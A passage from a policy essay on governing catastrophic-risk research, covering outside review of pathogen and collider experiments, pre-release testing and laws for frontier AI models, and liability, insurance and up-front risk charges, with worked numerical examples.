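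Rappert offers several explanations. Reviewers usually judge one experiment at a time, and each experiment adds only a little to what earlier papers have revealed. Reviewers also tend to take the benefits of research for granted while demanding evidence of harm. Many systems rely on scientists to flag their own work, although few scientists know much about how someone might misuse it. Rappert suggests funders should consider whole lines of research when they decide what to support, which would also make the assessment happen earlier, when refusing is easier.

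Scientists may also drop dangerous work before anyone reviews it. In a 2007 survey that Rappert describes, nearly one in six respondents had changed their research in some way because they worried about bioterrorism. Only 16 per cent of those invited completed the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to reply.

### Delay, vagueness and lost benefits

Researchers object that oversight can delay useful work for years. The two bird flu projects passed peer review in 2013 but did not get money for the disputed experiments until 2019, though most of that delay came from the funding pause and the oversight review took about a year.

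Imperiale and Casadevall argue in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) that "reasonably anticipated" is too subjective for most scientists and editors to apply. Both served for nine years on the biosecurity board that considered the H5N1 papers. The 2026 policy has attracted the same criticism. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch thinks the policy could be too permissive, too restrictive or anything in between, depending on how officials apply it.

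One of its definitions is meant to be more precise. Research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think it is possible but highly unlikely. Applied strictly, this definition could exempt an experiment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating a pandemic pathogen, even though the expected loss (the chance multiplied by the harm) might be unacceptable.

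The ASM, a professional society for microbiologists, says the bans will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Imperiale and Casadevall add that nobody can measure the value of research while it is under way, and that years of controversy may put young scientists off the field.

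They also describe a case in which caution delayed a useful discovery. In 2013, scientists reported a new botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. Later research showed that existing antitoxins did work. Withholding the sequence had been reasonable given what the scientists knew, but it made this harder for others to discover.

Defenders of strict rules reply that the lost benefits may be small. When GAO interviewed eight experts, four said that this kind of research had helped produce vaccines and treatments for specific viruses, and the other four disagreed. Seven agreed that the research could be dangerous. The 2026 policy also allows the development of medicines and vaccines against biological threats and provides faster review in emergencies.

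Imperiale and Casadevall propose judging experiments by the importance of the scientific question instead of prohibiting certain types. This would help reviewers reject risky experiments with little purpose, but they would still need an estimate of the harm. In the running example, a question important enough to raise the benefit from 100 to 130 would justify the step, but reviewers can know this only if someone has worked out that the expected loss is 120.

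### Physicists reviewing their own collider

In the case of the Large Hadron Collider, nearly everyone qualified to judge the risk worked in the same field as the people who wanted to take it. CERN, which built the machine, asked five physicists, most of whom worked at CERN, to assess whether it could create something that would destroy the Earth. In June 2008, three months before the first beam, they concluded that there was no danger. They pointed out that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 full runs of the collider on Earth. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, made up of scientists from other institutions, endorsed their report.

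Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, argues that a court could not simply rely on such experts, because every potential witness either wanted to protect their career or feared for their life. Nearly 9,000 physicists were officially involved in CERN's experiments, and the collider had become the laboratory's main activity. Someone who doubted its safety would have had to challenge colleagues, employers and a project the field had awaited since the 1980s.

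No outside body was in a good position to stop the machine. CERN has legal immunity in Switzerland and France, and an American court dismissed a lawsuit for lack of jurisdiction. CERN's member states could have voted to halt the project, but they had paid for it. Johnson suggests that judges who cannot settle the physics should examine how much weak theory, faulty work, credulity or bias might have influenced the experts' conclusions.

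The physicists replied that they had published their arguments, so anyone with the right training could look for mistakes. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who was not involved in the project, did so in August 2008 and claimed that some black holes might still be dangerous. Giddings and Mangano, who had written the most detailed safety analysis, answered within weeks that Plaga had used inconsistent equations. The physicists would also have died in any disaster, so they had a strong reason to take that risk into account.

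Publishing an argument partly makes up for its authors' lack of independence from CERN, because outsiders can check the facts it relies on, such as the number of cosmic rays that hit the Earth. Publication gives less protection against an error that the whole field shares, such as the flawed argument from the Earth's survival that Tegmark and Bostrom corrected.

Present bias probably had little influence on the assessment. Loyalty and career interests can affect an expert's judgment years before an experiment as well as on the day. The timing of the review was a greater weakness. By 2008 CERN had spent billions on the collider, so even a neutral panel would have had to choose between running and abandoning a finished machine.

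### What outsiders can do about AI releases

AI companies often let outsiders test new models before release. The testers include government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They usually see a nearly finished model for a limited time, and the company decides what else to show them. They can publish a warning only if their agreement with the company allows it. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI had required approval from OpenAI staff before the report could be published.

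Laws now give outsiders more information, but none of the three main ones requires official approval before a release.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Whatever the company allows | None |
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model itself | Since August 2026 the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, or fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
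| California, since January 2026 | A published safety framework and a report on each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part; some further information goes only to the state | No power to block; fines of up to 1 million dollars per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar documents, plus reports of safety incidents within 72 hours to a new state office | No power to block; fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones |

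The EU has the strongest powers, but officials are likely to use them after a model is on sale. Withdrawing the model would stop some of the harm, unless the developer had let people download it. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip the evaluation if a model is similar to one that has proved safe enough, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

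California's law requires companies to describe any outside testing but not to arrange it. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

Outside testing of AI also tends to come late. By the time a model is ready to test, the company has paid to train it and may have chosen a launch date. Testers could do more to prevent a mistake if they and the company agreed before training began on which results would delay the release. Government could then enforce that agreement, because testers who depend on the company for future access have a reason not to insist on a delay.

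### Whether reviewers and governments are short-sighted too

The EU recently postponed some of its AI rules just before they were due to apply. Its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027, and moved those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). The amendment did not delay the separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk.

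The postponement is weaker evidence of present bias than its timing suggests. Legislators adopted the rule and then postponed it just before it took effect, like the person who plans to refuse a loan and accepts it on the day. However, the Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, well before the deadline, explaining that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That was new information, even though starting on the standards earlier might have avoided the problem. A second postponement as December 2027 approaches, with the standards complete, would be better evidence of present bias.

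Elections give politicians another reason to neglect rare disasters. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens during a four-year term is about 0.4 per cent, while the cost of prevention falls entirely within the term. A politician who cares mainly about what happens before the next election may therefore do too little, even if they have no present bias.

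Voters seem to encourage governments to favor disaster relief over preparation. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared disaster spending in American counties with later election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about 15 dollars in later damage. Voters may notice relief more easily, so the study does not measure present bias. It also concerned floods and storms, which are much more common than the catastrophes considered here.

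Staff turnover has similar effects. An official who expects to change jobs in two years probably won't have to answer for a bad approval, and a new administration may discard its predecessor's rules. The White House spent a year preparing the 2024 pathogen policy for use, and a new president ordered its replacement the day before it was due to take effect.

Company boards are often less independent than public reviewers. Directors who own shares may gain as soon as a successful launch raises the company's value, so they can face the same temptation as the managers they supervise. Paying directors a fixed fee, or making them hold their shares for several years, would remove most of the immediate reward, but they would still have little reason to consider harm that the company will never pay for.

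Reviewers who understand a dangerous field have usually worked in it, and may later want grants or jobs in it. The new American review body will operate through a federally funded research centre, and ASPR says this arrangement should protect the body's independence. Recruiting experts from neighbouring fields would also help, because they can follow the technical arguments but do not compete for the same funding.

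### Evidence that review changes decisions

No study appears to compare decisions about catastrophic risks with and without outside review. The four HHS cases come closest, since peer reviewers had approved each project before the department changed it or refused part of it. But officials chose which projects to refer, and nobody knows whether the changes prevented any harm. Comparing the years before and after 2017 would not help much, because the funding pause and the Covid-19 pandemic also changed what researchers proposed.

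Officials could use the random checks in the 2026 policy to estimate how often self-assessment fails, which four hand-picked cases cannot show. Suppose researchers declare that 1,000 proposals carry no special danger, and the review body checks 250 of them at random. If 5 of those should have gone to review, then probably about 20 of the 1,000 should have.

A funder could test the effect of review more directly by asking two kinds of panel to judge the same proposals, one made up of people who work on similar projects and the other of qualified outsiders. If the funder told some panels of each kind that the work would start next week and others that it would start next year, it could see whether either group was more lenient when the start date was closer. It could also measure the effect of sunk costs by telling some panels that the laboratory had already bought its equipment.

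## Liability, insurance and charges paid at the start

Unlike outside review, liability and insurance leave the decision with the people who want to go ahead, but make them pay for the harm. Whether this restrains a present-biased developer depends on how much they can pay and when payment is due.

### Paying before or after an accident

Suppose the developer in the running example, who faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 120,000, cares about harm only because a court will make them pay for it. With a beta of 0.7, the developer values the expected damages of 120 at only 84 when deciding whether to launch. That is less than the immediate gain of 100, so the developer goes ahead. If the law requires insurance and the insurer charges 120 at launch, the developer compares a gain of 100 now with a payment of 120 now and doesn't launch.

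A developer who owns only 10,000 can't pay more than that, whatever a court orders. Their expected damages are 10, which weigh 7.

| What the developer must pay | Value of the step with a beta of 1 | Value of the step with a beta of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Damages after an accident, with enough assets to pay in full | −20 | +16 |
| Damages after an accident, with assets of 10,000 | +90 | +93 |
| A premium of 120 at launch | −20 | −20 |
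| A premium of 120 one period after launch | −20 | +16 |

In the first row, present bias adds 36 to the value of the step. The lack of assets adds 110, even for a patient developer. A court could offset the bias by awarding damages of more than about 143,000, which the developer would value at over 100 when deciding whether to take the step. This would work only if the developer had enough assets to pay the award.

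The developer with 10,000 would not buy full insurance voluntarily, because it would cost 120 and save them an expected payment of 10, so the insurance has to be compulsory. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites Boomhower's study of oil drilling as evidence that such a requirement can improve environmental outcomes. That study concerns firms that could escape their debts through bankruptcy, so it supports the argument about assets more than the argument about timing.

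Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. An insurer can restore that incentive by charging careful customers less. For example, a developer with a beta of 0.7 skips a precaution that costs 10 today and prevents an expected harm of 12 later, but takes it if doing so lowers today's premium by 12. The discount works only if the insurer can see whether the developer has taken the precaution.

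A bond, which the developer deposits at launch and gets back if nothing goes wrong, is worse at separating risky steps from harmless ones. For a patient developer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it, a deposit of 10,000 has an expected cost of 10. For a developer with a beta of 0.7 who feels the deposit as an immediate loss, the cost is 10,000 − 0.7 × 9,990 = 3,007. The bond would stop this second developer from taking even a harmless step worth 100.

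A premium has its full effect on a decision only if the person deciding feels the cost immediately. A laboratory head may not mind a bill that the university pays, and a company can borrow to spread the cost. People also show so little present bias about money that, on average, liability alone would probably deter a developer who could pay the damages. Early payment probably matters most where managers focus on this year's profit. Trout argues that premiums help there by charging for possible future losses in advance, but concedes that insurers' own staff may sell cheap policies now and leave the claims to their successors.

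### A price for dangerous pathogen research

In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) proposed adding the expected harm to the public to the cost of a research grant. They had in mind experiments that make viruses more transmissible or harmful. Funders would weigh a project's scientific merit against this full cost, as they already do with the cost of salaries and equipment. Nobody would have to put a monetary value on the benefits, which are harder to estimate than the risks because researchers can't list in advance what they might discover.

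They suggest two ways of setting the price:

- **Compulsory insurance:** The laboratory is liable for accidents even if nobody was negligent, and must buy cover. Insurers have a reason to estimate the risk accurately, because they lose money if they set it too low.
- **A central charge:** A public body estimates the risk, and the laboratory pays the state. The charge can include deliberate misuse of published results, which a court might never trace to one paper.

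Liability without proof of negligence would change the outcome of cases like the 2007 escape of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England. Badly maintained drains caused the outbreak, but prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent. Farmers, consumers and the government bore the losses.

Under this proposal, research budgets might rise to cover the charge, so the researcher would not necessarily be poorer. The charge would then work mainly by making funders take account of harm to strangers, since funders usually decide too early for present bias to affect them much. It would restrain a researcher on the day of the experiment only if it fell due then and came out of money the laboratory could otherwise spend.

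Farquhar and colleagues also warn that laboratories may hide accidents if reporting them raises their insurance premiums. They suggest forbidding such increases, which would remove this deterrent to reporting but give laboratories less reason to prevent accidents.

### The dispute over the probability

The price depends on the chance of a pandemic, and published estimates of it differ enormously. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started from American records for 2004 to 2010. Staff at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, had four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of work, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. They multiplied this rate by a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infection would spread worldwide, which gave a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory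 worked on a potential pandemic virus.

They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of 7 billion people and kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected. They estimated that such a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, and put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The 2 million looks like a mistake, because their lowest assumptions give about 17 million deaths. A 0.01 per cent chance of 17 million deaths gives an expected toll of about 1,700, which is close to their 2,000.

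Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, calculated that an infection would spread beyond an infected worker at his own laboratory in Rotterdam less than once in 33 billion years. The laboratory had carried out one of the disputed bird flu experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, challenged nearly every step of his calculation.

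| Fouchier's assumption | Effect on the risk | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus | Starts below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year | A short record without a case is weak evidence, and many people with access rarely work in the laboratory |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | Divided by 10 | No data support the figure, and mistakes can bypass the equipment |
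| Vaccination of staff | Reduced by 65 per cent | Many workers in the original records already had such protection, so this counts it twice |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | Reduced by 80 per cent | Someone must notice the exposure, and the drug must work on the new strain |
| Treated, vaccinated workers shed less virus | Divided by 100 | Clinical evidence suggests a factor of 5 to 8 at best |
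| Quarantine | Divided by 100 | No data support the figure, and staff have missed infections before |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | Divided by 2 | The experiments were meant to show what could spread in people |

The first objection arises because, if no infection occurs in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 2,044, or 0.15 per cent. That is close to the 0.2 per cent that Fouchier rejected. Viruses have also infected laboratory staff in other countries. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) lists SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

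Multiplying the risk reductions from each safeguard also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If nobody notices an infection, neither quarantine nor prompt treatment can work. If one in ten infections goes unnoticed, even the strictest quarantine can't reduce the chance of spread by more than a factor of ten. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent out material they wrongly believed was harmless, so precautions in the original laboratory could not protect the recipients.

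Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has weaknesses too. They acknowledged that most of this work takes place in laboratories with better protection than ordinary level 3, and that a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. Both sides had also taken public positions on whether the research should continue.

A third estimate comes from Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that the US government hired during its funding pause. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the yearly chance that an accident in this research would cause a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent across all US laboratories doing it. It thought an escape of ordinary influenza viruses could kill 4 million to 80 million people. Multiplying these gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year.

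If each death is valued at 1 million dollars, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range implies a charge of 2 billion to 1.4 trillion dollars per laboratory-year, which would end the research. Fouchier's probability implies a charge of at most about 42,000 dollars, even with Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest death toll. But an insurer should not accept the lower figure outright, because if it gave Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate even a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, that would add two expected deaths, or 2 million dollars, per laboratory-year.

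### Liability and insurance for AI

Limited assets may matter less for the largest AI companies than for laboratories. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that themselves. Trout therefore thinks insurance would do more to counter competitive pressure, overconfidence and short-term thinking than to make up for limited assets.

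In 2025 Trout was not certain that OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb such a bill. Both have grown quickly since. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put their combined annualised revenue at 100 billion dollars by July 2026. Whether they could pay still depends on the size of the harm, and neither could cover a loss of 10 trillion dollars.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it and the court still existed, which they might not after a catastrophe.

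Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of 120,000 that nobody could collect, and a 1 in 20 chance of causing a related accident that does damage of 100. Punitive damages of 2,400 for the smaller accident have an expected value of 120, the same as the expected loss from the larger one, and a company with assets of 10,000 can pay them. Adding ordinary damages brings the expected bill to 125. But the bill comes later, so a company with a beta of 0.7 counts it as only 87.5 and goes ahead with a release that gains it 100. Insurance that covered the punitive damages would stop the release if the premium were due at launch, because the company would count the premium in full.

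The proposal depends on smaller accidents happening often enough. If the chance of one were 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would have to be 1.2 million, far more than the company owns. A company might also prevent the smaller accident without making the catastrophe any less likely. American law is another obstacle. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that few punitive awards much above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 24 times the ordinary damages.

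Insurers have so far been reluctant to cover catastrophic AI risk. In 2025 Trout reported that ordinary business policies probably covered most small AI accidents, such as a chatbot giving false information, because they did not mention AI. Insurers were starting to add exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Other insurers began to sell policies specifically for AI errors. Nearly all existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they do not cover many of the worst cases.

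Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic risk for a yearly premium of about 6 to 10 per cent of that amount. The market would probably fail to provide cover much above 500 million dollars. Trout therefore recommends compulsory cover of at least 2 billion dollars for the few most advanced developers, limited to named catastrophic risks. Either the developers would form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), or the government would make existing insurers share the risk. A developer could not buy the cover from a subsidiary that insured only its parent, because the developer would be paying itself.

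Even 2 billion dollars of cover is a small fraction of a 10 trillion dollar loss. If a company could earn 10 million dollars from a step, a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout would exceed that gain only if the risk were above 1 in 200. If the company counted the whole loss, it would stop at any risk above 1 in a million. A premium of 10 per cent of the cover would be 200 million dollars, the same as charging for the whole loss at a risk of 1 in 50,000. The insurer's extra charge for uncertainty might therefore make up for some of the missing cover, but it would also stop many safe projects.

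### Penalties that depend on earlier tests

In 2019 a California court ordered the paint maker Sherwin-Williams to help pay for the dangers of lead paint sold decades earlier, ruling that the company knew or should have known about them. Poggi and Strulovici begin with this case in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) and ask how the law can make firms investigate before a launch.

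In Poggi and Strulovici's model, a firm gathers evidence about its product's safety, at a cost for every moment it waits. It launches the product once the evidence of safety is strong enough, or abandons it once the evidence of danger is. A court can penalize the firm only if the product does damage, and the law caps the penalty. Poggi and Strulovici prove that the firm tests too little even if the court always imposes the maximum penalty. The proof requires the ratio of harm to benefit for society to be larger than the ratio of the maximum penalty to the firm's profit.

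A penalty that shrinks as the evidence of safety gets stronger can make a developer test more. For example, a developer with assets of 10,000 can pay 5 for a check that would reduce the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,000. If the penalty is always 10,000, the check reduces the expected penalty from 10 to about 3.3. With a beta of 0.7, the developer values that saving of 6.7 at only 4.7, so it skips the check. If the court waives the penalty for developers who have done the check, the saving rises to 10, which the developer values at 7, so it does the check.

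The waiver gives this developer a reason to spend at most 7 on the check, although the check saves the world 80. Changing the penalty imposed after a rare catastrophe therefore gives a weak incentive unless the firm has a great deal to lose. A premium that fell by 80 at launch would give a much stronger one. Poggi and Strulovici's model does not include present bias, which would weaken the incentive from any later penalty.

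Their rule depends on what the evidence shows, not on how much the firm spends. It therefore avoids the problem Chemarin and Orset found with negligence rules, under which a firm can pay for research and then ignore it. The rule assumes that the court sees honest evidence, but Jacob and Orset point out that firms may produce favourable findings to keep a product on the market.

Some harm cannot be discovered until customers have suffered it. In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee finds that making a seller pay ordinary damages for such harm can distort testing in both directions. The seller may test secretly, to withdraw or repair a harmful product before the public finds out. It may also test too little, because it fears that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result.

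### What nuclear power shows

Nuclear reactor operators in the US have had to carry insurance since 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act made them liable for accidents without proof of negligence and required them to buy as much insurance as the market would sell. The Act also capped their liability, and the government promised to pay for some of the damage above the insured amount. Operators and insurers had said they would not take part without public backing.

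A cap on liability removes much of the incentive to avoid risk. If the law limited liability in the standing example to 10,000, a fair premium would be only 10, and the step would be worth +90 to a developer whatever its beta. Farquhar and colleagues cite criticism that protecting operators from the largest losses encourages them to take too much risk.

Congress later phased out most of the government's promise and made operators share the cost of a major accident. By 2017 this shared coverage came to more than 10 billion dollars, but operators pay into it only after an accident. A present-biased operator would give such a payment too little weight. Each operator would also bear only a small part of the cost of its own accident, though sharing the cost of other operators' accidents would give it a reason to watch them.

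The first layer of insurance is closer to what the theory recommends. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts each premium according to what they find. Trout regards this as one of the clearest cases of an insurer acting like a regulator. The case shows that an insurer can check precautions and charge more when they are poor, but not how many accidents this has prevented. Government inspectors oversee the same plants, so we can't tell how much of a good safety record is due to insurance and how much to regulation.

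The Fukushima accident shows the limits of holding a company liable for more than it can pay. Japanese law put no cap on what the plant's owner would owe, but required financial cover of only 120 billion yen. After the 2011 accident, the economy ministry eventually estimated the total cost at about 21.5 trillion yen, and public money kept the company solvent. Unlimited liability had not led the company to protect the plant adequately against a large tsunami.

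### Unknown risks, extinction and relocation

Critics of compulsory insurance object that nobody can price an event that has never happened. Trout replies that insurers have coped fairly well with uncertain risks they had anticipated. The NotPetya cyberattack caused about 3 billion dollars of insured losses in 2017, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32 per cent of their premiums that year. Insurers did much worse with dangers they had overlooked, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long lockdowns of the Covid-19 pandemic. Even the successes involved losses thousands of times smaller than those of a global catastrophe, so they are weak evidence that insurers could price one.

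Trout adds that a crude premium can still discourage risky activity in general, even if it can't reward each precaution. Insurers can also refuse cover to companies that lack basic safeguards. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an explicit but uncertain estimate is better than an implicit one, because making an estimate explicit lets people see and dispute its assumptions.

Firms might also reveal what they know about the risk through their choices about liability. *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* (2018) proposes that firms either accept unlimited liability for their investors or pay what they believe limited liability is worth. A company that believed its risk was 1 in a billion would give up the protection for little in return. Its choice would reveal little about the risk of a catastrophe too large for even the investors to pay for.

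No insurer would survive human extinction, so none has a financial reason to charge for that risk. The same problem arises with much smaller disasters. In the standing example, an insurer with 60,000 to lose could break even by charging 60, and the step would go ahead. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so they may not hold enough for a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000.

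A state charge can work even if a catastrophe would leave no one to compensate, because its purpose is to change the decision. Trout suggests that governments could charge for the risks that private insurers can't cover and spend the money on safety. Someone would still have to choose the probability of catastrophe used to calculate the charge, and officials would face political pressure to set it low.

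A charge could also drive work to countries with weaker safeguards. Suppose the standing step has an expected loss of 120 at home and 240 abroad. The expected loss then exceeds the world's gain by 20 for each step taken at home and by 140 for each one taken abroad. A charge that stops the work at home therefore does more good than harm only if fewer than one project in seven moves abroad.

Farquhar and colleagues expect many scientists to stay because they want to work at leading laboratories. They also suggest that top journals could require proof of insurance wherever the work took place. Researchers who moved abroad would then still need insurance to get credit for publishing in those journals. This would work only if journals required the insurance to start before the experiment, and it would not restrain companies that don't want to publish.
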